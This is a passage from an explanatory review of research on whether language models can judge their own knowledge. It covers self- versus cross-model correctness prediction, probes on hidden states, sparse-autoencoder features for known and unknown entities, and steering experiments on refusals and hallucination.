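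These correlations describe the models as a group. To find out whether a model's confidence describes that model in particular, Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. When one model said yes to a question and the other said no, they checked whether the first did better on it. They summarized each pair with Kendall's τ, which is 0 if confidence doesn't indicate which model will do better and 1 if it always does. The average was slightly above chance, at 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. But a strong model that says yes often, paired with a weak one that says yes rarely, would produce a positive τ without any knowledge of particular questions. Among pairs with similar accuracy, τ fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH.

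On MATH, τ averaged 0.072 and stayed about the same among pairs of similar accuracy. The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through problems at length before answering. These mixed pairs had a median τ of 0.129, while pairs of the same type showed no significant effect. The models' written reasons showed that reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it first and then said yes, which explains the difference. A simple detector flagged these cases by looking for equations, numbered steps and phrases such as "therefore".

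Moran and Whiting define metacognition as judging an ability without using it, so they exclude cases where a model bases its confidence on an attempt at the question. This is a choice of definition, and if Koriat's account is right, people's confidence judgments wouldn't count as metacognition either. An attempt is still a good source of confidence, although it takes about as much computation as answering the question.

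### What a yes or no can miss

Moran and Whiting measured what models report, and a model could have information about its own knowledge that it doesn't report. Each model answered yes or no once per question, so it couldn't express degrees of confidence. The researchers also asked a representative model on each benchmark the same question 20 times. The share of yes answers still predicted that model's success less well than the average of all the models' single answers, with one near-tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.622 from its own answers and 0.750 from the group average. But the group average benefits from cancelling out different models' errors, which repeated answers from one model can't do.

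The reasons models wrote before answering yes or no contained information that the final answer didn't reflect. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the written reason, such as the reason's length and how often it used words like "maybe" and "wait". For Gemini Flash on LegalBench, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.474 for the model's own answers. A good part of that advantage came from the question, since the question's features alone gave 0.662. The classifier had also been trained on graded answers. Longer reasons predicted wrong answers on every benchmark.

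How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected answers with stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Some models had given uninformative yes/no confidence in separate tests, but their numerical confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well. Three of Google's Gemma 3 models showed the opposite pattern. Ackerman reports that models' token probabilities suggest an internal signal they could use to judge their own knowledge. All 20 of Moran and Whiting's models could have such a signal without it affecting their yes/no answers. Neither Cacioli's result nor Ackerman's shows that the missing information is specific to one model, because numerical confidence and token probabilities can also track question difficulty.

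### Whether the scale comes from people

Models could have learned a common scale of difficulty from human writing, as the first section suggested. That scale might then resemble how hard people find the questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models' ratings of exam questions with difficulty measured from real students' results. The rank correlation averaged only 0.28, and across exams it ranged from 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 and GPT-5 0.34.

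The models agreed with each other more than with the students, so they seem to share a scale of difficulty that isn't simply the students'. Noise accounts for some of the mismatch. When Li and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over four versions of the prompt, three of which told it to act as a weak, average or strong student, the mean correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's rose to 0.47.

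The models and the students also found different questions difficult. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. A model that rated difficulty exactly as students experienced it would therefore have badly underestimated its own chances on these questions. The models' actual ratings also predicted their own errors poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.56 and a best of 0.67, for GPT-5. This isn't a fair test of self-knowledge, though, because the models were shown the correct answer and asked how hard the question was for students.

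Human writing could still be the source of the scale. People who discuss medicine online rarely have exam statistics, and a model may learn from them which topics sound difficult, regardless of which ones students get wrong. Pareto AI suggests three possible origins, more than one of which may apply: overlapping training data, similar post-training, and a tendency of large models to develop similar internal representations. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have people and models predict their own success on the same questions. Li and colleagues asked models about students, while Moran and Whiting asked models about themselves, on different material.

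## Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

In a cross-model comparison, researchers give a second model the first model's marks and check whether it predicts the first model's success as well as the first model does. This controls for question difficulty without requiring a list of the cues that make a question look hard, because both models can read those cues.

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test with two identically designed 12-billion-parameter models. One had trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each model learned to produce P(IK) from how its own answers to trivia questions were graded. The table shows the average P(IK) on test questions that only one of the models answered correctly.

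| | 650 questions that only the repeated-data model got right | 826 questions that only the web-data model got right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repeated-data model's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Web-data model's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Difficulty alone can't produce this pattern, because if one set of questions looked easier, both models would give it the higher average. But each model had trained only on its own marks, so it could have learned which subjects it was good at, like the model with the lookup table earlier.

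A second experiment removed that difference by training both models on the same marks. Both reached an AUROC of 0.863 when predicting the repeated-data model's success. When predicting the web-data model's success, the web-data model reached 0.872 and the repeated-data model reached 0.846. Kadavath and colleagues called these results mixed but encouraging, and found similar results on the questions where the two models differed.

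Mixed results of this kind are easier to compare with a single number. Let *a<sub>jk</sub>* be the AUROC when model *j* predicts model *k*. Some models are better predictors in general, and some are easier to predict. As a rough approximation, suppose these two effects add up, and that a model gains a further σ when it predicts itself:

$$a_{jk}=s_j+t_k+\sigma\,\mathbf 1[j=k]$$

The average of the two self-predictions minus the average of the two cross-predictions then leaves only σ:

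$$\sigma=\tfrac12(a_{11}+a_{22})-\tfrac12(a_{12}+a_{21})$$

For Kadavath and colleagues' pair, σ is 0.013. That is a small self-advantage, and it comes from a single pair of models.

### Predicting an answer is not predicting its correctness

Binder and colleagues found a much larger self-advantage when models predicted their own responses. In one task, a model received the beginning of a sentence and had to predict the second character of the continuation it would write. In others, it predicted whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

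Each model trained on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model trained on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On datasets that neither had seen in training, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. On average, the models were about 15 percentage points more accurate at predicting themselves than at being predicted by the other model. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more training examples did not close the gap.

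Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first computing the answer internally and then working out the property they were asked about. A model that would name Sydney as the capital of Australia could correctly report that the second letter of its answer would be "y". The simulation would not show that the answer was wrong, but it could indirectly help the model judge how likely it is to be right, since a model that internally gives "Sydney" a probability of only 0.4 could report 40% confidence. Binder and colleagues propose this possible mechanism for confidence but did not test it.

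Studies of other behaviour disagree on whether models predict themselves better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's explanation of a decision helped observers predict its later decisions more than another model's explanation did. But when Blandfort and Pawar averaged other models' predictions about themselves, the average correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the model's own predictions. As with Moran and Whiting's group average, though, averaging favours the other models.

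### Two large models trained on each other's marks

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the comparison on correctness with newer and larger models. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B wrote paragraph-length answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model with the answer key marked them. The researchers then trained each model on roughly 10,000 marked examples of its own answers and, separately, on roughly 10,000 of the other's. The prompt asked whether the named model would answer correctly, and they took the probability of "yes" as the predictor's confidence. In a second version, the predictor also saw the answer. The two models have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size, so training should affect them in similar ways.

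| Model whose success is predicted | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize that, when predicting from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly, Llama was right 77.6% of the time and Qwen 78.2%. These accuracies are weak evidence about self-knowledge. Llama answered 78.3% of the MMLU questions correctly and Qwen 83.5%, so always predicting success would have matched or slightly beaten all four question-only predictors.

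AUROC is more informative here. From the question alone, Qwen predicted itself better than Llama predicted Qwen, by 0.031, while Llama predicted itself slightly worse than Qwen predicted Llama, by 0.006. This gives a σ of 0.0125, almost the same as for the two models from 2022. For two pairs of smaller models, the reported AUROCs give a σ of 0.009 (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.005 (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B).

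All four values are positive, but they are no larger than the noise in these experiments. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's prediction of itself is reported twice, with AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.730. So the evidence doesn't establish that a model can predict from the question whether it will answer correctly better than another model can. Any such advantage is far smaller than the one Binder and colleagues found for predicting behaviour.

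When the predictor also saw the answer, σ became negative, at about −0.017 for the large pair and −0.014 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A predictor that sees the answer can check it against its own knowledge, but as with P(True), a model tends to find its own wrong answers plausible, while another model may have the knowledge to reject them. This also explains why a stronger model often predicts better. With answers shown, Gemma 3 4B predicted its own results with 68.7% accuracy, while Gemma 3 27B predicted the 4B model's results with 83.1% accuracy.

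Training might also overwrite whatever self-knowledge a model starts with. To check this, Xiao and colleagues had five untrained models each predict its own success and that of the other four. The table gives the AUROCs, with self-predictions in bold.

| Model whose success is predicted | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | **0.633** | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
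| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | **0.695** | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | **0.717** | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | **0.794** | 0.633 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | **0.587** |

Qwen3-8B, in the fourth column, was the best predictor of every model, but it predicted itself less well than it predicted any of the others. The five self-predictions average 0.685 and the twenty cross-predictions 0.694. Differences in general strength cancel out in this comparison because, within each group, every model appears equally often as predictor and as target. The predictors probably saw the answers, because these scores are much higher than those in a separate untrained test of two of the same models. In that test σ was 0.029, but the AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.67.

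### One predictor for eight models

If predicting success depends mostly on information that models share, one model's marks should help to predict another's. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a general predictor on the marked MMLU answers of eight models, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They also trained eight single-model predictors from Qwen3-8B, each on one model's marked answers. When the predictors were shown the models' answers, the general predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the single-model predictors, and it did better for all eight models.

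Qwen3-8B was itself one of the eight models. It predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.835 after training only on its own marks, and 0.867 after training on all eight models' marks. This second, general predictor reached 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, whose marks were not in its training data. A predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own marks reached 0.853.

Some of this advantage must come from the amount of data, since the general predictor trained on eight times as many examples as any single-model predictor. Training time does not explain all of it, because the general predictor still predicted Llama 3.1 8B better, by 0.912 to 0.894, when Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of predictor until they stopped improving. More examples from Llama itself might have helped as much as examples from other models, but the researchers did not test that.

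Much of what the general predictor learned was how to check answers. When it was given only the question, its AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.890 to 0.781, though the single-model predictor's fell further, from 0.857 to 0.735. The model's identity mattered little, since removing its name from the prompt lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847 in a version that included the question and the chosen option.

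Xiao and colleagues conclude that estimating correctness is a skill shared across models, learned from records of success and failure rather than through introspection. Their results support the claim that most of a predictor's accuracy comes from information shared across models. A developer who wants reliable confidence scores would therefore do better to use a strong model and many answers marked right or wrong than to have each model judge itself. But models could also have some knowledge of their own, which a test on all of MMLU may not detect.

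### How agreement hides a difference

Two models often succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes either one's record a good guide to the other's. Suppose that each model gets 70 of 100 questions right and that they agree on 80, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong. The numbers in each group follow:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **First model right** | 60 | 10 |
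| **First model wrong** | 10 | 20 |

Someone who knows only the second model's record can predict the first model's results by copying it. These predictions are correct for 80 of the 100 questions. The first model's 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The copied record ranks 1,200 of these pairs correctly and ties on 800. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 1,600/2,100, or 0.76. On the 20 questions where the two models' results differ, every prediction is wrong, so the accuracy and the AUROC are both zero.

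A probe on the second model's hidden states could exploit the same overlap. If those states indicate whether the second model will answer correctly, they will also predict the first model's success fairly well, although they contain nothing about the first model. The two probes could therefore tie over the full set of 100 questions either because neither model has information about itself, or because each has plenty and the models agree so often that one model's information is nearly as useful as the other's.

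One way around the problem is to choose tasks on which models rarely give the same response. Naphade and colleagues did this in Introspect-Bench, which has four tasks. A model predicts a particular word of its next reply, predicts which side it will take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, identifies which of several similar prompts produced a text it wrote, and writes clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word. Without any special training, models did better on these tasks about themselves than other models did on average (p = 0.021).

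The responses may have been less varied than Naphade and colleagues intended. For each item, they found the two most similar responses among 11 models and measured how similar their embeddings were, with 1 meaning that the embeddings point in the same direction. The averages ranged from 0.77 for the clues to 0.94 for the dilemmas. More importantly, no task has a model predict whether it will get a factual question right. The benchmark supports the idea that a self-advantage is easier to find when models behave differently, but it doesn't show whether models have a self-advantage in judging their own competence.

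### Factual questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to correctness by separately examining the questions on which two models' results differ, which they call the disagreement subset. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B), with questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, without the supporting documents) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K, a set of school maths problems).

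For each model, the researchers trained several probes to predict its marks. The self-probe read the model's own hidden states at the last token of the question. The external probes read the states of the other two models, or of an embedding model of similar size, for the same question. The researchers repeated this at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs, then subtracted the best external probe's score from the self-probe's.

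On the full datasets, the external probes did about as well as the self-probes, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' findings. Only Gemma showed a consistent self-advantage on factual questions, and its hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models. This suggests Gemma simply encodes questions better. The models' results matched on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

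The results were different on the disagreement subsets, which contained between 805 and 2,320 factual questions for each pair of models. The next table shows the self-advantage in AUROC from a version that also used the states of a fourth, larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as an external source.

| Model whose success is predicted | Questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | All | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
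| Gemma-2-9B | Disagreements | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Disagreements | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | All | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Disagreements | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The advantage on disagreements was positive in all nine cases and statistically significant in seven. It was significant in all nine when the larger model was excluded as a competitor, and a more flexible type of probe gave the same result. In mathematics, the self-probes did worse than the best external probes, slightly on MATH and much more on GSM1K (by 0.09 to 0.145 at the best layers), though the GSM1K subsets had only 142 to 216 problems.

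Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual gap as about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{a_{\text{self}}-a_{\text{ext}}}{1-a_{\text{ext}}}$$

With an external AUROC of 0.50, a share of 5% means a self-probe AUROC of only 0.525. Dividing the reported gaps by the shares gives approximate scores. On all the factual questions, self-probes scored roughly 0.74 to 0.80. On the questions where the models disagreed, they scored roughly 0.50 to 0.57, and the best external probes scored 0.48 to 0.56. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging across layers raises the self-probe scores to somewhere between 0.53 and 0.59. So even with access to a model's own states, a probe predicted only slightly better than chance which of these disputed questions the model would get right.

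### Whether the selection favours the self-probe

In the worked example, copying the second model's record scored 0.76 on all the questions but zero on the disagreements, because the selection keeps only the questions on which the two models' records differ. If an external probe partly detects its own model's success, that signal will likewise help it on the full set and hurt it on the disagreements. The selection may therefore have replaced a test that hides a self-advantage with one that creates a false one or exaggerates a real one.

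On the 20 selected disagreements, a probe that detects only difficulty, and rates these questions as equally hard, would score 0.5. A probe that detects whether the external model knows the answer would score 0, and one that detects whether the target model knows it would score 1. If the target's own states revealed only difficulty, while the external model's states revealed that model's knowledge, the self-probe would score 0.5 and beat the external probe, despite containing no information about whether the target knew the answer.

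Ashuach and colleagues discuss a different objection, that disagreements are simply harder to predict. They reply that greater difficulty should lower the performance of both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes' performance fell further. That reply doesn't answer the earlier objection, because selecting on disagreement would itself make the external probes' performance fall further. They say they did not retrain the probes on the disagreements because an external probe could then learn to detect the external model's success and predict that the target model would fail. This avoids that distortion, but the probes had still learned from the full datasets to treat the external model's success as a sign that the target model would succeed.

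The mathematical results may not answer the objection, even though the same selection gave external probes no disadvantage there. The selection penalizes external probes only if the external model's states predict that model's own success. In mathematics, success may depend on steps that neither model has taken by the end of the question. If so, those states would contain little predictive signal for the selection to reverse.

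The scores limit how large the penalty can be. If external probes had mostly been predicting their own models' success, their AUROCs on the disagreements would have fallen far below 0.5, but the best probes stayed close to 0.5. The weaker external probes may have fallen further, and 0.5 is only an approximate benchmark, because probes trained on the target's marks could also learn which subjects it is strong or weak in. Still, most self-probes score slightly above 0.5, so the penalty probably doesn't account for the whole gap between self-probes and external probes.

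The selection can penalize an external probe only if the external model's states contain information about that model's own success that doesn't apply to the target, so the objection itself depends on hidden states containing model-specific information. The gap could also arise if one model encoded public features such as fame better than another, but on the full datasets the external states were generally just as informative. Most likely, hidden states contain some model-specific information about factual success, and the size of the gap is an unreliable measure of how much.

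A third model would allow a fairer test. Researchers could use Gemma's states to predict Llama's success on questions where Llama and Qwen disagree. Gemma's results would match Llama's on some of these questions and Qwen's on others, so the selection would not automatically make Gemma's record a wrong prediction of Llama's. Researchers could also report the σ from the first part of this section for these questions, to separate self-knowledge from the general quality of each model's states.

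### Where the advantage appears in the network

Ashuach and colleagues found that the self-advantage on factual disagreements grows with depth. It is almost absent in the early layers, becomes reliable around layers 10 to 15, and is larger towards the end of the network. They argue that this fits how the recall of stored facts builds up as the model processes the question. The selection is the same at every layer, so it can't create this pattern by itself. But an external model's knowledge of its own success may also build up with depth, which would make the penalty grow too. On either explanation, something specific to the model becomes readable in the middle layers.

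In MATH, by contrast, the difference stayed near zero at every depth, and in GSM1K the external probes did better at most depths. Ashuach and colleagues take this to mean that a problem's structure determines its difficulty, and that any capable model can detect that structure. But success may instead depend on steps the models have not yet taken, and probes that use only the question can't distinguish between these explanations.

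For factual questions, much of the signal depends on the names and nouns. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that only listed the people and things it mentioned, and trained new probes on the model's states for that sentence. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, these probes kept about three-quarters of the original probes' advantage over guessing, and on Mintaka they kept about half. On GSM1K, where the nouns are things like savings accounts, they did no better than chance. A name shows how famous a person is, and it may also trigger whatever this particular model has stored about that person. Either could help a probe, and the experiment doesn't separate the two because it used only each model's own states.

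## Recognizing known names and facts

If a model's training text contained a lot about a person, the model should process that person's name differently from a name that never appeared in the text. Researchers have found parts of the hidden state that differ between familiar and unfamiliar names, and have tested the effects of changing them.

### Taking a hidden state apart

A probe needs marked examples of whatever it is supposed to detect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for each state. For a hidden state *x*, it computes a strength *a<sub>j</sub>* for every direction *d<sub>j</sub>* in the dictionary, sets the low strengths to zero, and adds up what remains:

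$$\hat x=b+\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j,\qquad \mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert a(x)\rVert_0$$

Here *b* is a constant. Training minimizes the loss on the right, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each nonzero strength. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, the SAE describes each hidden state of 2,048 numbers using 50 of the dictionary's 32,768 directions. Many directions are active on texts that share something recognizable, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers call these directions features. They name each feature by reading the texts that activate it, so the names are interpretations.

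### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs to look for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 complete statements about them, such as who directed a film or where a player was born. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this misclassifies some names, because a model can guess a fact correctly without recalling it, or recall other facts about a name but not the ones tested.

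They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name and counted how often each feature was active. A feature's separation score for known names is the difference between two shares:

$$s^{\text{known}}=f^{\text{known}}-f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8 for known names, the difference between the two rates. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown names. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. They ruled out features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of the smaller Gemma's 26 layers, and then levelled off.

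In the smaller Gemma, the known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers had repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, and they included it in a further check using 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Model | New songs that activated the known-entity feature | New songs that activated the unknown-entity feature |
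|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The pattern is in the expected direction, but the features are far from perfect detectors. Nearly half of the new songs did not activate the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma model, and more than a fifth activated the known-entity feature in the larger one. Some of the new songs' titles may still have appeared in the training data.

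Another possibility is that the features respond only to how predictable a name's tokens are, since "Jordan" is easy to predict after "Michael". Ferrando and colleagues reject this explanation because the features' activity on web text was only weakly correlated with the probability of the current token. The highest correlation, 0.067, came from the known-entity feature in the smaller Gemma. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that feature was active on only 0.6% of tokens. Even if those tokens were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.08, not much higher than the observed value. A comparison restricted to names would be more informative.

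### Steering towards refusal or invention

To test whether the features influence refusals, Ferrando and colleagues moved to the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained partly on examples of declining to answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names. At the end of the name and the end of the user's message, they added a feature's direction to the hidden state:

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,d$$

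The researchers set α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the smaller Gemma raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of name, while adding the known-entity direction reduced them slightly. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. This drop is better evidence than the steering results that the model ordinarily uses the direction, because changing the weights doesn't force an unusually large value into the hidden state.

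Steering also made the model act contrary to what it could recall. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

The results depend on the steering strength, α. When Ferrando and colleagues asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born, the unsteered model answered "Berlin, Germany". With α at 200, it replied that it lacked access to such information. At 500, inside the range used in the main test, it called him a professional soccer player, and at 700 it asked for the correct spelling of his name. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma. In Llama, the unknown-entity direction raised refusals, but the known-entity direction did not lower them.

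The features also affect recall. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. In Gemma, early heads gather information about a name at its last token, and later heads carry facts from there to the position where the answer begins. For Kawhi Leonard, one later head promoted the words "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promoted "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attended more strongly to known names. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

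Ferrando and colleagues compared these effects with those of ten random features. The known-entity direction raised attention significantly more than the random features did in all ten comparisons for each Gemma model and in seven for Llama. The unknown-entity direction lowered it in nine comparisons for the smaller Gemma and all ten for Llama, but in only one for the larger Gemma. Where the effect is real, it makes the refusal results harder to interpret. A steered model may refuse because the feature signals that the name is unknown, or because the feature has stopped the later heads from retrieving the fact.

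The SAEs were trained on the base model, before any chat training, yet the directions they found also changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. In this case, training on refusals seems to have connected the model's knowledge to its expressions of doubt, which imitating human text doesn't do.

The connection to the model's explicit claims about what it knows was weaker. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given name and required to answer yes or no, the smaller Gemma leaned towards yes even for unknown names. Adding the known-entity direction pushed it only slightly further towards yes.

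### A refusal that recognition suppresses

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. They replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable substitute containing 30 million features, and drew graphs of how those features raised or lowered each other's activity on a single prompt. They then tested each graph by changing the features in the real model. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

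One prompt used the name Michael Batkin, which was unfamiliar to Claude. Without chat formatting, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Claude apologized and said it could find no record of him. In the graph for the apology, a group of "can't answer" features promoted the refusal. Features that are active on chat prompts in general activated this group, so Claude declines by default. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, strengthened the effect.

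When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated others that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These suppressed the "can't answer" features, which are active by default, and Claude answered "Basketball". A model with such a default could decline questions about names it has never processed, because it only has to recognize the names it knows. Nobody could train it on every unknown name.

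Most of the interventions fitted this account. Boosting the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and the other changes worked only when they were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

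The researchers also asked Claude to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors. Claude replied that it couldn't confidently name one, and the known-answer features were inactive. For Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly, Claude refused to answer. Karpathy's name had been familiar enough to switch off the refusal.

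These features were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan. If Claude had required stronger recognition before answering, it might have declined, but it would also have declined some questions it could answer about moderately familiar people.

### A familiar name, a stored fact and a correct answer

The Karpathy case shows that a model can recognize a name without having the requested fact. A model can also have a fact stored and still answer incorrectly. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) examined such errors. In most of them, the model failed to extract the fact in its middle layers. In others, the correct answer gained probability partway through the network, but later layers suppressed it.

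The language of the question can have the same effect. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the base version of Gemma 2 2B completed an English sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is with "Paris", with a probability of 47.1%. In Arabic, its most likely completion was "Dubai", at 31.9%.

| Question | Familiar name | Stored fact | Answer |
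|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | No | Declined |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Apparently not | Wrong |
| The Eiffel Tower's location, asked in Arabic | Yes | Yes, at least in English | Wrong |

A model can also be right without having stored the fact, for example by guessing the country from the sound of a city's name. A detector that responds only to familiar names would favor answering both questions that the models got wrong in this table. One that detects whether the particular fact is available could have prevented the error about Karpathy. To catch an answer like "Dubai", a detector would need to respond to correctness, or at least to a conflict between two things the model has stored.

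### Signals of coming recall

Language models often recall some facts about a name but not others. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on 3,669 players, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of them (51%), the model recalled at least one fact correctly and got at least one wrong. A feature that responds only to the name would be the same for the facts the model got right and the ones it got wrong.

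They therefore trained probes at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed both the name and the question about it but has not yet answered. The probes separated "known" facts from "forgotten" ones with an AUROC of 0.896 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.846 for Pythia 12B, an older open model. For the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, it was 0.551. In Pythia 1.4B, whose developers saved copies throughout training, the signal was absent at the start and appeared early in training, so it did not come from the model's random starting weights.

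The labels make the task easier than predicting whether an answer will be right. Tamoyan and colleagues called a fact known if most of the correct answer's tokens that they could classify were among the model's 500 most likely tokens, and forgotten if most were in the least likely 30% of the vocabulary. They left out facts that fell between the two bands. A correct answer ranked 400th would count as known, although the model would be very unlikely to give it.

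A probe could also do well by recognizing which kind of fact the prompt is about. Genres come from a short list, so the right genre may rank among the top 500 tokens for almost any film, even one the model doesn't know. The researchers removed prompt templates whose wording gave away the label, but they mainly compared the probe with a random baseline, which can't rule out this shortcut. A stricter test would use only the 1,865 partly known names and compare facts of the same kind.

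Ferrando and colleagues tested a signal closer to correctness. In the chat version of an earlier Gemma model, they found a feature whose activity at the end of the question tended to differ between right and wrong answers. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732, excluding questions the model refused. The same feature was active on ordinary text about undisclosed medical conditions and fires of unknown cause. It seems to represent the idea that information is missing, which the model could apply to its own knowledge or to a question that looks obscure.

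### Wrong answers that the model recalls

Internal signals may distinguish recall from guessing without distinguishing true answers from false ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided wrong answers into those that draw on associations with the subject and those that don't. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is using a strong association with Obama, though he was born in Honolulu. If a model has no information about a person called Brenda Johnston and gives Portland as her birthplace, the answer has little to do with her name.

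To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives the AUROC of several signals for separating correct answers from each kind of error.

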